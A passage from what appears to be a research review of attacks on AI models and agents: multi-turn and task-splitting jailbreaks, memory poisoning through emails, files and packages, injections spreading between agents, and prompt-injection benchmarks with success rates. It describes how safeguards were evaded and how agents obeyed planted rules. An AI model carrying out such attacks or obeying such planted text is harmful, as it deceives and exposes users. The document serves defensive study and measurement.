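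Placing a warning before and after the input is simpler and worked better in one test, cutting the per-question success rate of attacks with 205 examples from 61% to 2%. Anil and colleagues left the warning's effect on ordinary requests to future work, and they attacked only models from 2023.

### Splitting a task into innocent parts

Crescendo and many-shot jailbreaking both end with an openly harmful question, which a model or filter may still recognise. An attacker can avoid asking one by splitting the task into parts that are each acceptable, like the harmless tool calls described earlier that cause harm when combined.

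Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, respectively. It says the firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on known software flaws. The firm reported 11 possible breaks, one of which Anthropic judged to be permitted work. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that were each defensive or educational on their own, and had never told the model the target or the aim. When testers stated the aim, the safeguards blocked the request.

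Six of those ten sessions produced no working attack. In the other four, the testers needed a second, less capable model to finish the job, and Anthropic expects that such models could produce comparable results on their own. Splitting the attack into harmless parts therefore got past the safeguards but helped the testers little. It also took skilled people a lot of manual work, and people who already know how to do it need less help.

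### Whether turns matter or only attempts

In 2025, some researchers argued that multi-turn attacks succeed mainly because they give the attacker more attempts. On this view, a fair comparison for a five-turn attack is five separate single-message attacks.

*AutoAdv* (2025) reports that its automated attack succeeded 35% of the time with one turn and 86% with five, and attributes the increase to gradual steering and feedback from the model's replies. But five independent attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, would succeed at least once 88% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model may refuse some requests every time, so this calculation overstates the effect of repetition. Still, the increase is not by itself evidence that conversation adds anything beyond extra attempts.

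Zhang, Wei and colleagues used 159 harmful requests to test how much of the success of five published attacks depends on how much interaction the attacker is allowed and how success is judged. The original set-ups let an attack exchange up to 50 messages with the model. The restricted set-up allowed at most ten, with three retries per turn and no restarts. Separately, they counted a success only if three different automated judges agreed that the attack had worked. The table gives the attack success rate per request against GPT-5.

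| Attack | Original set-up | Restricted budget | Three judges agree | Both restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |

Three of the attacks lost much of their success when they had fewer chances, as the argument implies. Lenient judging explains even more of the apparent success of Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door, which look strongest in the first column but are among the weakest in the last. Crescendo's success barely changed. Zhang, Wei and colleagues also found that rerunning one fixed strategy with some randomness eventually did about as well as planning a different strategy for each run. This shows the value of repeating conversations, but not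 that repeating single messages would do as well.

*MultiBreak* (2026), by contrast, gave each harmful aim one attempt, either as a single message or as a conversation, and found that the conversations succeeded more often. Different methods produced the two kinds of attack, so better writing could explain some of the gap. The same problem affects a comparison in *M2S* (2025), which cites success rates above 70% for people attacking over several turns and below 10% for automated single messages. *M2S* also condenses conversations into single messages and reports that these keep much of the original effect. This makes sense because the model receives the whole conversation as one string anyway.

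*ADVERSA* (2026) tested newer models, with five conversations each for Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The attacker succeeded in four of the 15 conversations, three of them in the first round. In the other, GPT-5.2 firmly refused at first, then complied in the second round after the attacker reframed the request. *ADVERSA* treats this as the clearest sign in its data that later turns matter, but the new framing might have worked just as well in a fresh conversation.

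The strongest evidence that earlier turns change later answers comes from experiments that allow only one attempt. Anil and colleagues varied only the examples before the question, Sinha and colleagues varied only the share of earlier answers that were wrong, and both changes affected what the model did next. Earlier turns therefore do more than give an attacker extra attempts. It is less clear how much they contribute to the published success rates of conversational attacks, and extra attempts and generous judges probably explain a large part of those rates. Settling this would require giving the same attacker the same number of messages, once within a single conversation and once with a fresh start for every message, and having the same judges score both.

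### How a recent model fares

Models have become harder to attack this way. With both restrictions in place, Crescendo succeeded on 67.3% of requests against GPT-4o and 18.3% against GPT-5, although OpenAI's filters may account for some of the improvement. An automated attacker built by the security firm Gray Swan held conversations with Fable 5.1 about 100 harmful questions and 100 whose answers could be used for good or harm. The attacker got useful information on two questions, both from the second group.

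Those results come from systems with safeguards around the model. Anthropic also tests the model without its production filters, and long conversations remain a weak point in those tests. Anthropic's policy experts describe a user's character, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 plays that user over several turns. The ranges are Anthropic's margins of error.

| Subject | Single messages, no system prompt | Conversations, no system prompt | Conversations, with the claude.ai system prompt |
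|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 99.67% | 90% (± 5) | 88% (± 6) |
| Child safety | 99.90% | 84% (± 6) | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.30% | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |

The first column gives the share of harmful requests for which the reply did not assist the harm, while the others give the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout, by rules written for each subject. The prompts also differ, so the fall from 99.67% to 90% does not measure the effect of conversation. The rules can be strict. In the self-harm tests, Anthropic's reviewers criticised replies that acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief, even though those replies also discouraged it and directed the user to human help. If a model scores 60%, the other 40% of conversations may therefore include some in which it did not assist self-harm.

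Length alone probably doesn't explain the gap either. If each turn independently had a 99.67% chance of going well, it would take about 32 turns for the chance of a faultless conversation to fall to 90%. The remaining explanations are harder material, stricter rules and the influence of earlier turns, but the scores don't separate their effects.

The transcripts suggest that earlier turns have some effect on later answers. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. In one election test, a user kept rewording a request for a list of supporters with invented identities. The model refused each time, but while refusing it described how someone could put such a list together. A filter that only checked whether the model had refused would pass all of these answers.

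The system prompt of Anthropic's own chat service made a large difference on self-harm and child safety, but no detectable difference on elections. Companies that build on the model through its API don't get that prompt, so they would have to write a similar one themselves.

### Judging the whole conversation

The obvious defense against all these attacks is to judge the whole conversation. The check receives Hₜ, including the latest reply, and decides whether the exchange is heading toward harm. It can then detect a slow escalation, a long run of suspicious examples, or several harmless parts that combine into something harmful.

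If such a check rereads the whole conversation after each turn, it has to process 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 turns' worth of text in a 20-turn conversation, instead of 20. It also needs a criterion for what counts as a bad direction, and judges differ widely on that. Foot-in-the-Door's own judge counted 71.1% of its attempts on GPT-5 as successes, but all three judges agreed on only 12.0%.

The larger problem is false alarms, because innocent conversations can escalate too. A nurse may move from general questions about a drug to questions about overdoses, and a novelist may spend an hour developing a plausible fraud. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is malicious, and that a check catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would catch 95 malicious ones and flag about 5,000 innocent ones, so about 98% of its alarms would be false.

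Anthropic's filters against hacking illustrate the trade-off between preventing misuse and allowing legitimate work, whether or not they read whole conversations. Because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking than earlier models, Anthropic gave its filters a wider safety margin and accepts that they will block some legitimate work. They interrupt defensive programming less often than Fable 5's filters did but more often than those of Claude Opus 5. In some cases, an older model answers the blocked request, so a user blocked by mistake gets a weaker answer rather than none. The claude.ai system prompt had a smaller drawback, raising the model's refusal rate for harmless single requests on sensitive subjects from zero to 0.34%.

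Judging a whole conversation also doesn't help when the attacker uses several. In one of the Trajectory Labs sessions, the testers had Fable 5.1 write components in fresh conversations, and the second model wrote the part that aimed the attack at its target. No single conversation contained the whole plan. A company could compare all of a user's conversations, though this would give users somewhat less privacy, and the company still wouldn't know what the user had asked another company's model.

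## How manipulated input persists in memory and spreads between agents

If an agent has a memory, manipulated input may persist even after the user starts a new conversation with an empty context. Many agents now save notes about the user and past tasks, and put some of those notes into the context of later conversations. If the notes include text planted in a stranger's email, that text can affect a meeting the user books months later, long after deleting the email.

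### Write, store, recall, act

Suppose the stranger's email again claims that every invitation must include an outside scheduling address. Memory can carry the claim forward in four steps:

1. Write: when the session ends, a model goes through what happened and picks out what seems worth keeping. It notes that invitations must include the scheduling address.
2. Store: the software saves the note, perhaps merging it with an older one about how the user likes meetings arranged.
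3. Recall: weeks later, the user asks for a meeting with someone else. The software searches its notes for related ones, much as RAG searches documents, and adds them to the context.
4. Act: the model puts the outside address on the guest list.

The record of who made the claim usually disappears at the first step, when the model saves a note to memory. In the original session, the claim was in an email from an unknown sender, under a tool tag. In the note, it is in the model's own words, next to things the user actually asked for.

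Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe the process with two equations. With slightly changed letters, they are:

M′ = M ∪ W(x, M)

y = G(x′, R(x′, M′))

M is the memory before the first session, and x is that session's input, including any document the user supplies. W writes new notes, R retrieves notes relevant to the later input x′, and G produces the answer y. The attacker controls only part of x. Because x doesn't appear in the second equation, the later session can't recover who wrote which part of it unless W recorded this.

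Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MemHarmBench*, argue that permission to supply information shouldn't include permission to set rules. In one example, an imported note contains an instruction to name a different company as the recipient in future expense summaries. The agent keeps this as a rule and still names the wrong company after someone removes the note.

The researchers built 288 cases of this kind and ran them on four combinations of agent and model. Where an agent had kept a rule from outside content, it followed the rule in 59% to 76% of later tasks. On average, in 56% of these tasks it followed the rule, completed the user's task and showed no sign of trouble. In the first session, the agent was explicitly asked to adopt a workflow convention, which made it easier to get a rule into memory. The percentages therefore show what happens once a bad rule is in memory, but give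 little indication of how often one gets in.

### Summaries and start-up files

An agent can also lose track of sources within a single session, when software such as Codex compacts a long conversation into a summary. The summary might say that the user wants a meeting on Thursday and that invitations need the scheduling address, giving both statements equal authority even though they arrived under different role tags.

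The consultancy Convective's *AI Agent Memory Poisoning* recommends that summaries include facts but never rules, and that the software reload the real instructions after each compaction. This would help with the scheduling address but not with a false deadline for travel claims, which looks like any other fact.

Coding agents also load instruction files at start-up, such as CLAUDE.md in Claude Code and AGENTS.md in Codex. These plain-text files hold project conventions and the user's standing preferences. Users write them, agents sometimes update them, and many people copy them from public collections. The model generally treats the whole file as the user's instructions, no matter who wrote each line.

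In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) planted harmful rules in such files and in the notes those files refer to, then gave agents ordinary tasks. The table shows the attack success rate over ten trials.

| Model | Add code that prints the user's private key | Install a package with known flaws | Recommend a particular credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
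| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

Each rule was in a different file, so the columns aren't directly comparable. Zero successes in ten trials is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. GPT-5.2 accepted the rule in the middle column and scored zero only because it told the user to install the package instead of installing it itself. In one run it copied the rule from a notes file into AGENTS.md, which loads automatically, and so gave the attacker's text more authority.

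In runs with several sessions, Opus 4.7 never followed the rule to add code that prints the key, but it left the rule in the file every time. A user who later switched to a weaker model would still be exposed. Haiku 4.5 added the code in 60% of first sessions and 100% of later ones, apparently because it found its earlier code in the project and treated it as a precedent.

Gadgil and colleagues assumed that the attacker could already alter the files. Their early attempts to make agents overwrite the files with outside text did not easily succeed. Cisco found a way to alter memory files through software packages, an attack that OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* calls MemoryTrap. A user asks Claude Code to set up a downloaded project and approves the installation of its packages. One package runs a script that rewrites Claude Code's memory files for every project.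 The version Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of such files into the system prompt. When Cisco's researchers asked the affected assistant where to keep a secret key, it recommended the shared source code.

Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. It also said that it treats anything running with the user's permissions as trusted, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. This is reasonable as a point about access, since a malicious script with those permissions could steal files directly. But the memory files also let the attacker survive reboots and present bad advice as the assistant's own.

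### How little access is enough

AgentPoison, published by Zhaorun Chen and colleagues in 2024, was the first well-known attack on agent memory. It made the strong assumption that an attacker could write directly to an agent's memory or knowledge base. The researchers planted malicious records designed to be retrieved whenever a request contained a chosen trigger phrase. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on average with under 0.1% of the entries poisoned.

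Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* that an outsider can rarely edit an agent's memory or put a trigger into someone else's request. Their attack, MINJA, needs only an ordinary account on an agent whose users share one memory. The attacker asks questions that lead the agent into faulty reasoning, for instance that one patient's data is now stored under another patient's number. The agent saves this reasoning as an example and follows it when another user asks something similar.

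One study tested agents built on GPT-4 and GPT-4o that handled medical records, shopping and quiz questions. On average, 98.2% of the attack queries produced a malicious record in the agent's memory, and 76.8% of the victims' queries then led to the wrong reasoning. Giving each user a separate memory would prevent this attack unless the attacker took over the victim's account.

More recent attacks reach a private memory through something the user's assistant reads. Pulipaka and colleagues hid a reusable piece of text in news articles, legal filings, code and other documents, to make assistants save a false memory about the user. They tested writing separately from the later steps, so that a model that rarely wrote false memories would still face enough of them. These are the results for memories meant to change an agent's actions, when the later request was on a related subject:

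| Model | Wrote the false memory | Recalled it, once stored | Acted on it, once recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

Nearly all of Sonnet's resistance came at the writing step, and it was weaker there for false memories about the user's preferences and beliefs, which Sonnet wrote 64.2% of the time. Across the six models tested, recall fell to between 13% and 18% when the later request was on an unrelated subject, so a false memory about invoices will probably go unused until the user asks about invoices.

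*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) showed that a single email could plant a false memory in a personal agent. The attacker needs the user's email address but can't see how the agent responds. The researchers trained a model to write the emails by having it practise on a local imitation of a personal agent. An attack counted as a success only if the agent stored the false memory, didn't reveal this in its visible reply, and gave a different answer in a later session.

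On 56 test cases, the attack succeeded against GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw, a personal agent, 87.5% of the time when the agent checked the mail on a schedule and 75.0% when the user asked it to check. For Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 71.4% and 48.2%. Five older, handwritten kinds of attack never succeeded against either model, so a test that used only those would have made the agents look safe.

Zhang and colleagues' choice of cases somewhat favoured the attacker. They started with 200 cases and kept only the 108 in which a false memory changed GPT-5.4's behaviour when they inserted it directly.

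### Competition from honest entries

A memory with few honest entries is easier to poison than one with many, at least if the honest entries are similar to the planted ones. Dong and colleagues kept the number of attack queries fixed and increased the number of honest queries in the memory from 25 to 100, which is still few for a memory that many people share. For questions about patients' records, the attack success rate per victim query fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. It fell only from 95.6% to 88.9% for medication questions and from 98.9% to 97.8% for shopping. The researchers suggest that the drop was larger for patient records because those queries were short and similar, so honest ones often displaced malicious ones in the search results.

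Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested fuller memories in *MemoryDojo*, loading about 50 ordinary conversations (roughly 500 messages) into each of five memory systems. They then added malicious text to one tool result and had an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna carry out a series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks.

| Memory system | Runs in which the text reached memory | Later tasks that recalled it | Later tasks in which the agent acted on it | Runs with at least one such task |
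|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.6% | 38.0% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 5.3% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 96.0% | 7.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 47.6% | 19.4% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 96.8% | 44.2% | 5.3% | 45.2% |

Without the honest history, every system recalled the text more often and the agent acted on it more often. Letta recalled it in 55.7% of later tasks when the history was absent. Even with the history, 5.3% of tasks was enough for the attack to work at least once in 45.2% of Memora's runs, because a run averaged about 22 tasks. The history was general chat, which probably competed little with notes about banking or travel. A memory full of honest notes on the attacker's subject might offer more protection.

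Mem0 failed to save the text about half the time, possibly because it uses a model to extract short facts from each session. The rewriting that removes a claim's source can evidently remove the claim too. Graphiti saved the text every time but rarely returned it, because its searches return relationships between things and omit much of the stored wording.

### Protecting what the agent stores

The direct way to avoid losing a note's source is to store it with the note. The mail software has each email's sender and date, so it could attach them to any note the model derives from that email. When the model later recalled the scheduling rule, it would see the rule labelled as a stranger's claim. This only works if the label is kept when notes are merged or summarised. A note that combines the user's words with the stranger's should keep the stranger's label. Otherwise, an attacker could get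 the model to trust their text by having it merged with honest text.

Few systems seem close to this. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do. They found no benchmark that tests the complete chain of records, and little reporting of tamper-protected records.

Setting notes to expire limits how long a false one can do harm. In runs without the chat history, the malicious text lost influence over later sessions in four of Yang's five systems even without expiry. Letta was the exception, probably because it keeps a core set of notes in every context. But expiry would also delete legitimate preferences, and it doesn't stop an attacker who acts just before the victim does.

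Another difficulty is that an agent may recall a malicious rule, follow it, and save a new note about having done so. When Yang and colleagues optimised texts for each memory system, 63% of the A-MEM sessions that recalled malicious text recalled at least one later copy. Each copy would need to inherit the original's expiry date, or every use of the rule would extend its life. Removing duplicates is simpler and stops some crude attacks. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that one earlier attack had to store the same text hundreds of times.

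A system can also review each note before saving it. In one version of this, Zhang and colleagues had the user ask the agent what it had done. The attack's complete success rate against GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw fell from 75.0% to 1.8%, but the false memory was still saved 67.9% of the time. The agent's answer gave the user a chance to notice and delete the false memory, but that doesn't help when the agent checks mail unattended.

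Automatic review also makes mistakes. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag any query that might be risky. For the agent that handled patients' records, it caught 123 of 135 attack queries but also flagged 34 of 50 honest ones. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that checking entries as they are written to memory works much less well when the attack isn't a plainly malicious entry. For example, two notes can each look harmless and cause trouble only when the agent recalls them together.

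Pulipaka and colleagues got better results with carefully tuned instructions that told the model not to form memories from outside content. These cut the share of false preference memories that GPT-5.5 wrote from 99.8% to 1.2%, and Kimi's from 95.0% to 6.2%. When they adapted the attack to these instructions, the rates rose to 15.2% for GPT-5.5 and 64.6% for Kimi.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that agents that save and recall memories eagerly perform better on long tasks but also give attackers more openings. Saving and recalling less would therefore reduce the risk but also lose some of that performance.

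### From one agent to the next

Agents increasingly read what other agents write. The inbox assistant might hand the booking to a separate calendar assistant, or send an email that the colleague's assistant reads. Either message can include the stranger's claim. A calendar assistant that would ignore an unknown sender may accept the same request from the inbox assistant, which normally passes on the user's wishes. As with a memory note, the claim's original source is lost, because the receiving agent sees only who sent the latest message.

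Two studies from 2024 were the first to show text spreading this way. Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built Morris II, named after a 1988 internet worm, and tested it on email assistants that used RAG. An assistant stored a malicious email. When it retrieved that email to draft a reply, the model copied the malicious text into the reply, and the recipient's assistant then stored it too. The researchers used this method to send spam and extract personal data in a test environment.

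*Prompt Infection*, by Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari, examined how injected instructions spread through teams of agents that pass work to one another. Each compromised agent repeated the instructions in its output, so they could reach an agent that never read the original document. Lee and Tiwari also tried labelling every message that came from another agent, which reduced the spread considerably when they combined it with other safeguards.

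The evidence from 2026 is clearer about how manipulated input passes between agents than about its rate of spread. In the test by Chang and colleagues described earlier, a planted email got a team of agents to leak login keys, but the team ran on GPT-4o, an old model by then. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler of Cisco explains how a single poisoned memory can reach other sessions, users and subagents, which are agents that a main agent starts for part of a task. Gadgil and colleagues warn that a subagent on a weaker model may obey a rule that the main agent refused but left in place. None of these sources measures how many further agents each compromised agent compromises.

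### When an outbreak grows

That count decides whether an outbreak grows or dies out. If a compromised agent sends the text to *c* other agents, and each becomes compromised with probability *p*, the average number of new cases is

R = c × p

In two invented examples, every compromised agent contacts four others. If *p* is 0.2, R is 0.8. The average number of new cases then shrinks by a fifth at every step, and an outbreak compromises an average of five agents in total, including the first. If *p* is 0.3, R is 1.2, and the average number of new cases grows to about 6 at the tenth step and about 38 at the twentieth. With four contacts, R reaches the threshold of 1 when *p* is 0.25.

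Even above the threshold, an outbreak can die out by chance. With *p* at 0.3, the first agent fails to compromise any of its four contacts 24% of the time (0.7⁴), and about 60% of outbreaks that start from one agent eventually die out. An attacker who can send many first emails is still likely to start one that keeps spreading.

Two of the model's assumptions lead it to overestimate spread. The first is that every contact is new, but in a company's team of agents, the same few exchange messages repeatedly, so an outbreak soon runs out of new targets. The second is that the text is copied intact, but language models often reword or shorten what they pass on. Memory can make the model underestimate spread, because an agent that keeps a malicious rule for weeks may contact far more than four others.

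The assumption of a single, independent *p* is probably the least realistic. Agents built on the same model share its weaknesses, so a text that works on one is likely to work on the rest. Suppose a fifth of all agents run on a model that always obeys a certain text, and the other agents never obey it. If the vulnerable agents belong to one company and mostly write to each other, R among them is close to 4 until they run out of new contacts, even though the average *p* of 0.2 suggests that the outbreak will die out.

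Designers can lower either number. Limiting each agent to three contacts in the second example reduces R from 1.2 to 0.9. To lower *p*, a system can treat other agents' messages as untrusted input, pass along the original source of each claim, and accept only the fields a task needs, such as a date and a guest list. The stranger's address could still arrive in the guest list, so the calendar assistant would also need to check that the user had asked for that guest.

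## Testing with fixed sets of attacks

Most of the success rates given so far come from tests with the same basic design. Researchers give an agent some work, put hostile text where the agent may read it, and record what it does. In a static test, researchers write a fixed set of attacks before they know which systems it will be used on. Static tests are the most common kind because anyone can download one and run it on a new model.

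### The parts of a test

To test the inbox assistant, a researcher needs a legitimate task, such as booking the meeting, and an attacker's goal, such as sending the user's calendar to a stranger. The researcher also needs somewhere to put the attack text, in this case the stranger's email. A checker then decides separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. The checker could look for the new event in the calendar and for a message to the stranger in the sent mail.

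Researchers usually pair every task with every goal. These are invented results for four tasks and two goals:

| User's task | No attack | Goal: send the calendar to the stranger | Goal: forward the inbox to the stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the morning's emails | Done | Done, attack failed | Done, attack succeeded |
| Book a meeting with the colleague | Done | Done, attack succeeded | Not done, attack failed |
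| Find the deadline for travel claims | Done | Done, attack failed | Not done, attack succeeded |
| Move a meeting to the next free hour | Not done | Not done, attack failed | Not done, attack failed |

Three measures summarise the table:

- Utility without attack is the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody interferes. Here it is 3 of 4, or 75%.
- Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task despite the attack. Here it is 4 of 8, or 50%.
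- Attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Here it is 3 of 8, or 37.5%.

These outcomes can overlap, as *SecOPD* (2026) notes. In two of the three successful attacks above, the agent also did what the user wanted. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines utility under attack more strictly, counting only runs in which the attack had no side effects. That definition would lower utility here to 2 of 8, or 25%, so two papers can report different utility for identical behaviour.

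### InjecAgent and AgentDojo

Two tests from 2024 set the pattern for later ones. *INJECAGENT* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. Each request and each instruction uses a different tool. In one case, the user asks for reviews of a doctor, and a planted review tells the agent to book an appointment. Thirty of the attacker instructions tell the agent to do direct harm, such as transferring money or unlocking a door, and the other 32 tell it to steal private data and email it to the attacker.

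In this test, the agent receives a prewritten record in which it has already called the right tool and got the attacker's text back. A direct attack succeeds if the agent then calls the harmful tool. For a theft to succeed, the agent must call a tool that returns private data, which GPT-4 makes up, and then send that data.

An agent built on GPT-4 followed 23.6% of the attacks. When Zhan and colleagues preceded each attack with a fixed sentence telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, the rate rose to 47.0%. A version of GPT-4 trained to call tools followed 6.6% of the attacks without that sentence and 7.1% with it. These rates leave out invalid outputs, such as replies in the wrong format, because it is hard to tell from a garbled reply whether the model resisted the attack.

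In AgentDojo, the agent carries out whole tasks in simulated versions of an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, and it chooses its own tools. A payment changes the simulated account, and ordinary code checks the account afterwards. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the checker because an attack that fools the agent might fool the checker too.

AgentDojo originally had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker's goals, paired within each environment to make 629 cases. Its main attack was a message telling the agent to do another task first. The attack worked on GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases when the message used the correct names of the user and the model, 45.8% when it used neither name, and 23.2% when it used the wrong name for the user. The version in use in 2026 has 949 cases, 560 of them in the office environment.

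*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes how later tests kept this separation between the user's task and the attacker's goal. The tests differ mainly in how realistic their environments are and how far the agent has to get before an attack counts as a success.

### What has happened to the scores

Many newer models score far better on these tests. *IterInject* (2026) reports that InjecAgent's original attacks had a total success rate close to zero on four recent models. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that AgentDojo's built-in attack succeeded in 0.3% of cases against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence.

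In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran AgentDojo's tasks on 13 models. They gave the agent an extra tool that the attacker controlled, and put identical attack text in either the tool's result or its description. The table shows the attack success rate in each case for five of the models, averaged over the four environments.

| Model | Text in the tool's result | Text in the tool's description |
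|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 48.6% | 31.1% |

GPT-5.4 resisted all 403 attacks in tool results, a large improvement on GPT-4o. But Qwen3.5-Flash, also a recent model, did little better than GPT-4o on these attacks. Moving the attack text to the tool description changed which model looked safer in 35 of the 78 possible pairs. GPT-5 had a similar weakness to attacks in tool descriptions in MCP Security Bench, described earlier.

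Attack success rates rise again on a newer test, *INFUSE* (2026), which uses a language model as one of its judges. The rates were 12.6% for GPT-5.4, 26.3% for GPT-5 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano, so the more capable model was not always more resistant.

### LivePI

AgentDojo's bank and inbox are simulated, but for LivePI, released in May 2026, Zhao and colleagues installed the personal agent OpenClaw on a real server. They connected it to working test accounts for email and group chat, a live browser, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a limited balance. After each run, they could inspect the outgoing mail, transaction records and security settings.

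The test has 169 cases, drawn from seven sources of attack text, 12 ways of presenting it and five goals. The goals are to leak wallet details, disable the firewall, run an outsider's program, send out a summary of private email, and transfer cryptocurrency. An attack counts as a success only if the attack text influenced the run and the agent achieved the attacker's goal. GPT-5.3 judged each run, and the researchers also checked for concrete effects when the goal would produce them.

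| Source of the attack text | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat (three services) | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| File on disk | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code repository | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Web tutorial | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
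| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

Every group-chat attack succeeded against every model. Zhao and colleagues traced this to OpenClaw's software, which passed messages from anyone in the group to the model under the user role. A test that fed text straight to the models would have missed this flaw, and choosing a better model would not have fixed it.

The totals depend heavily on the mix of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 18 cases, and 15 of them were in group chats, which make up 9% of the test. If each of the five rows had equal weight, the attack success rate against it would be 30.4% instead of 10.7%. The risk to an actual user depends on where attackers place their text and what the agent reads, so neither figure measures it.

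Four repository cases are also too few to give a reliable percentage. Zhao and colleagues report no repeated runs and acknowledge that a judge from the same family as GPT-5.3-Codex could be biased.

### A simple filter and four tests

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, asked whether existing tests were hard enough to separate good defences from weak ones. They placed a language model between the agent and its tools. This filter receives the user's request and each tool result, and rewrites the result without any suspected injection. They didn't train it, and they used the same prompt for every test. These are the results with GPT-4o as the agent:

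| Test | Attack success rate, no defence | Attack success rate, filter | Utility without attack, no defence | Utility without attack, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.7% | 0% | 83.0% | 74.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 68.8% | 16.3% | 72.8% | 64.3% |
| InjecAgent, basic attacks | 8.3% | 0.3% | Not measured | Not measured |
| τ-bench, with attacks added | 56.1% | 0% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

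The paper's abstract describes this as perfect security on all four, which overstates the result on Agent Security Bench. The filter still had the lowest attack success rate there of the defences compared. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute the remaining successful attacks to harmless tools. The filter leaves requests to use these tools alone, but the test counts any use as an attack.

A filter that removed nearly every attack in existing tests missed some of the harder attacks that Bhagwatkar and colleagues wrote themselves, so at least part of its success came from easy tests. They conclude that researchers should stop relying on scores from InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench and use a corrected version of AgentDojo instead.

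### How a low score can mislead

A low attack success rate may show only that the agent isn't capable enough to carry out the attack. *WASP* (Evtimov, 2025) tested agents that use websites and found that attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often failed to finish what the attacker wanted, which the paper calls "security by incompetence". WASP therefore measures both how often an attack diverts the agent at any point and how often the agent completes the attacker's goal, as *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) explains. The completion rate describes the damage today, but the diversion rate is a better warning of what a more capable agent might do.

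AgentDojo can run each attacker's goal as an ordinary user request to check whether the model can do it at all, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes. Suppose a model completes 20 of 100 goals when a user asks, and 10 of those 20 when an attacker asks. Its attack success rate is 10%, but it carried out half of the attacks it was capable of carrying out.

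An agent can also score well because it never read the attack. One of WASP's original tasks was to post a comment on a software issue saying that someone was working on it. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that the attack was in the issue's description, which the agent didn't need to read. That study replaced the task with one in which the correct comment depends on whether the description mentions data loss. Rashidi's counts, described earlier, separate runs that reached the attack from runs that resisted it. *AgentDrift* (2026) found no such separate label in the attack tests it reviewed.

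Refusing to act is another way to get a good score. On τ-bench, Bhagwatkar and colleagues tried a detector that flags suspected injections. The attack success rate was 0%, but the agent completed only 6.9% of its tasks when there was no attack, compared with 51.7% without the detector. Ma and colleagues found a smaller loss with PIGuard, a filter that stopped all of AgentDojo's built-in attacks on every model they tried but cut utility by a quarter to a half when there was no attack. InjecAgent would not show this loss because it doesn't measure utility.

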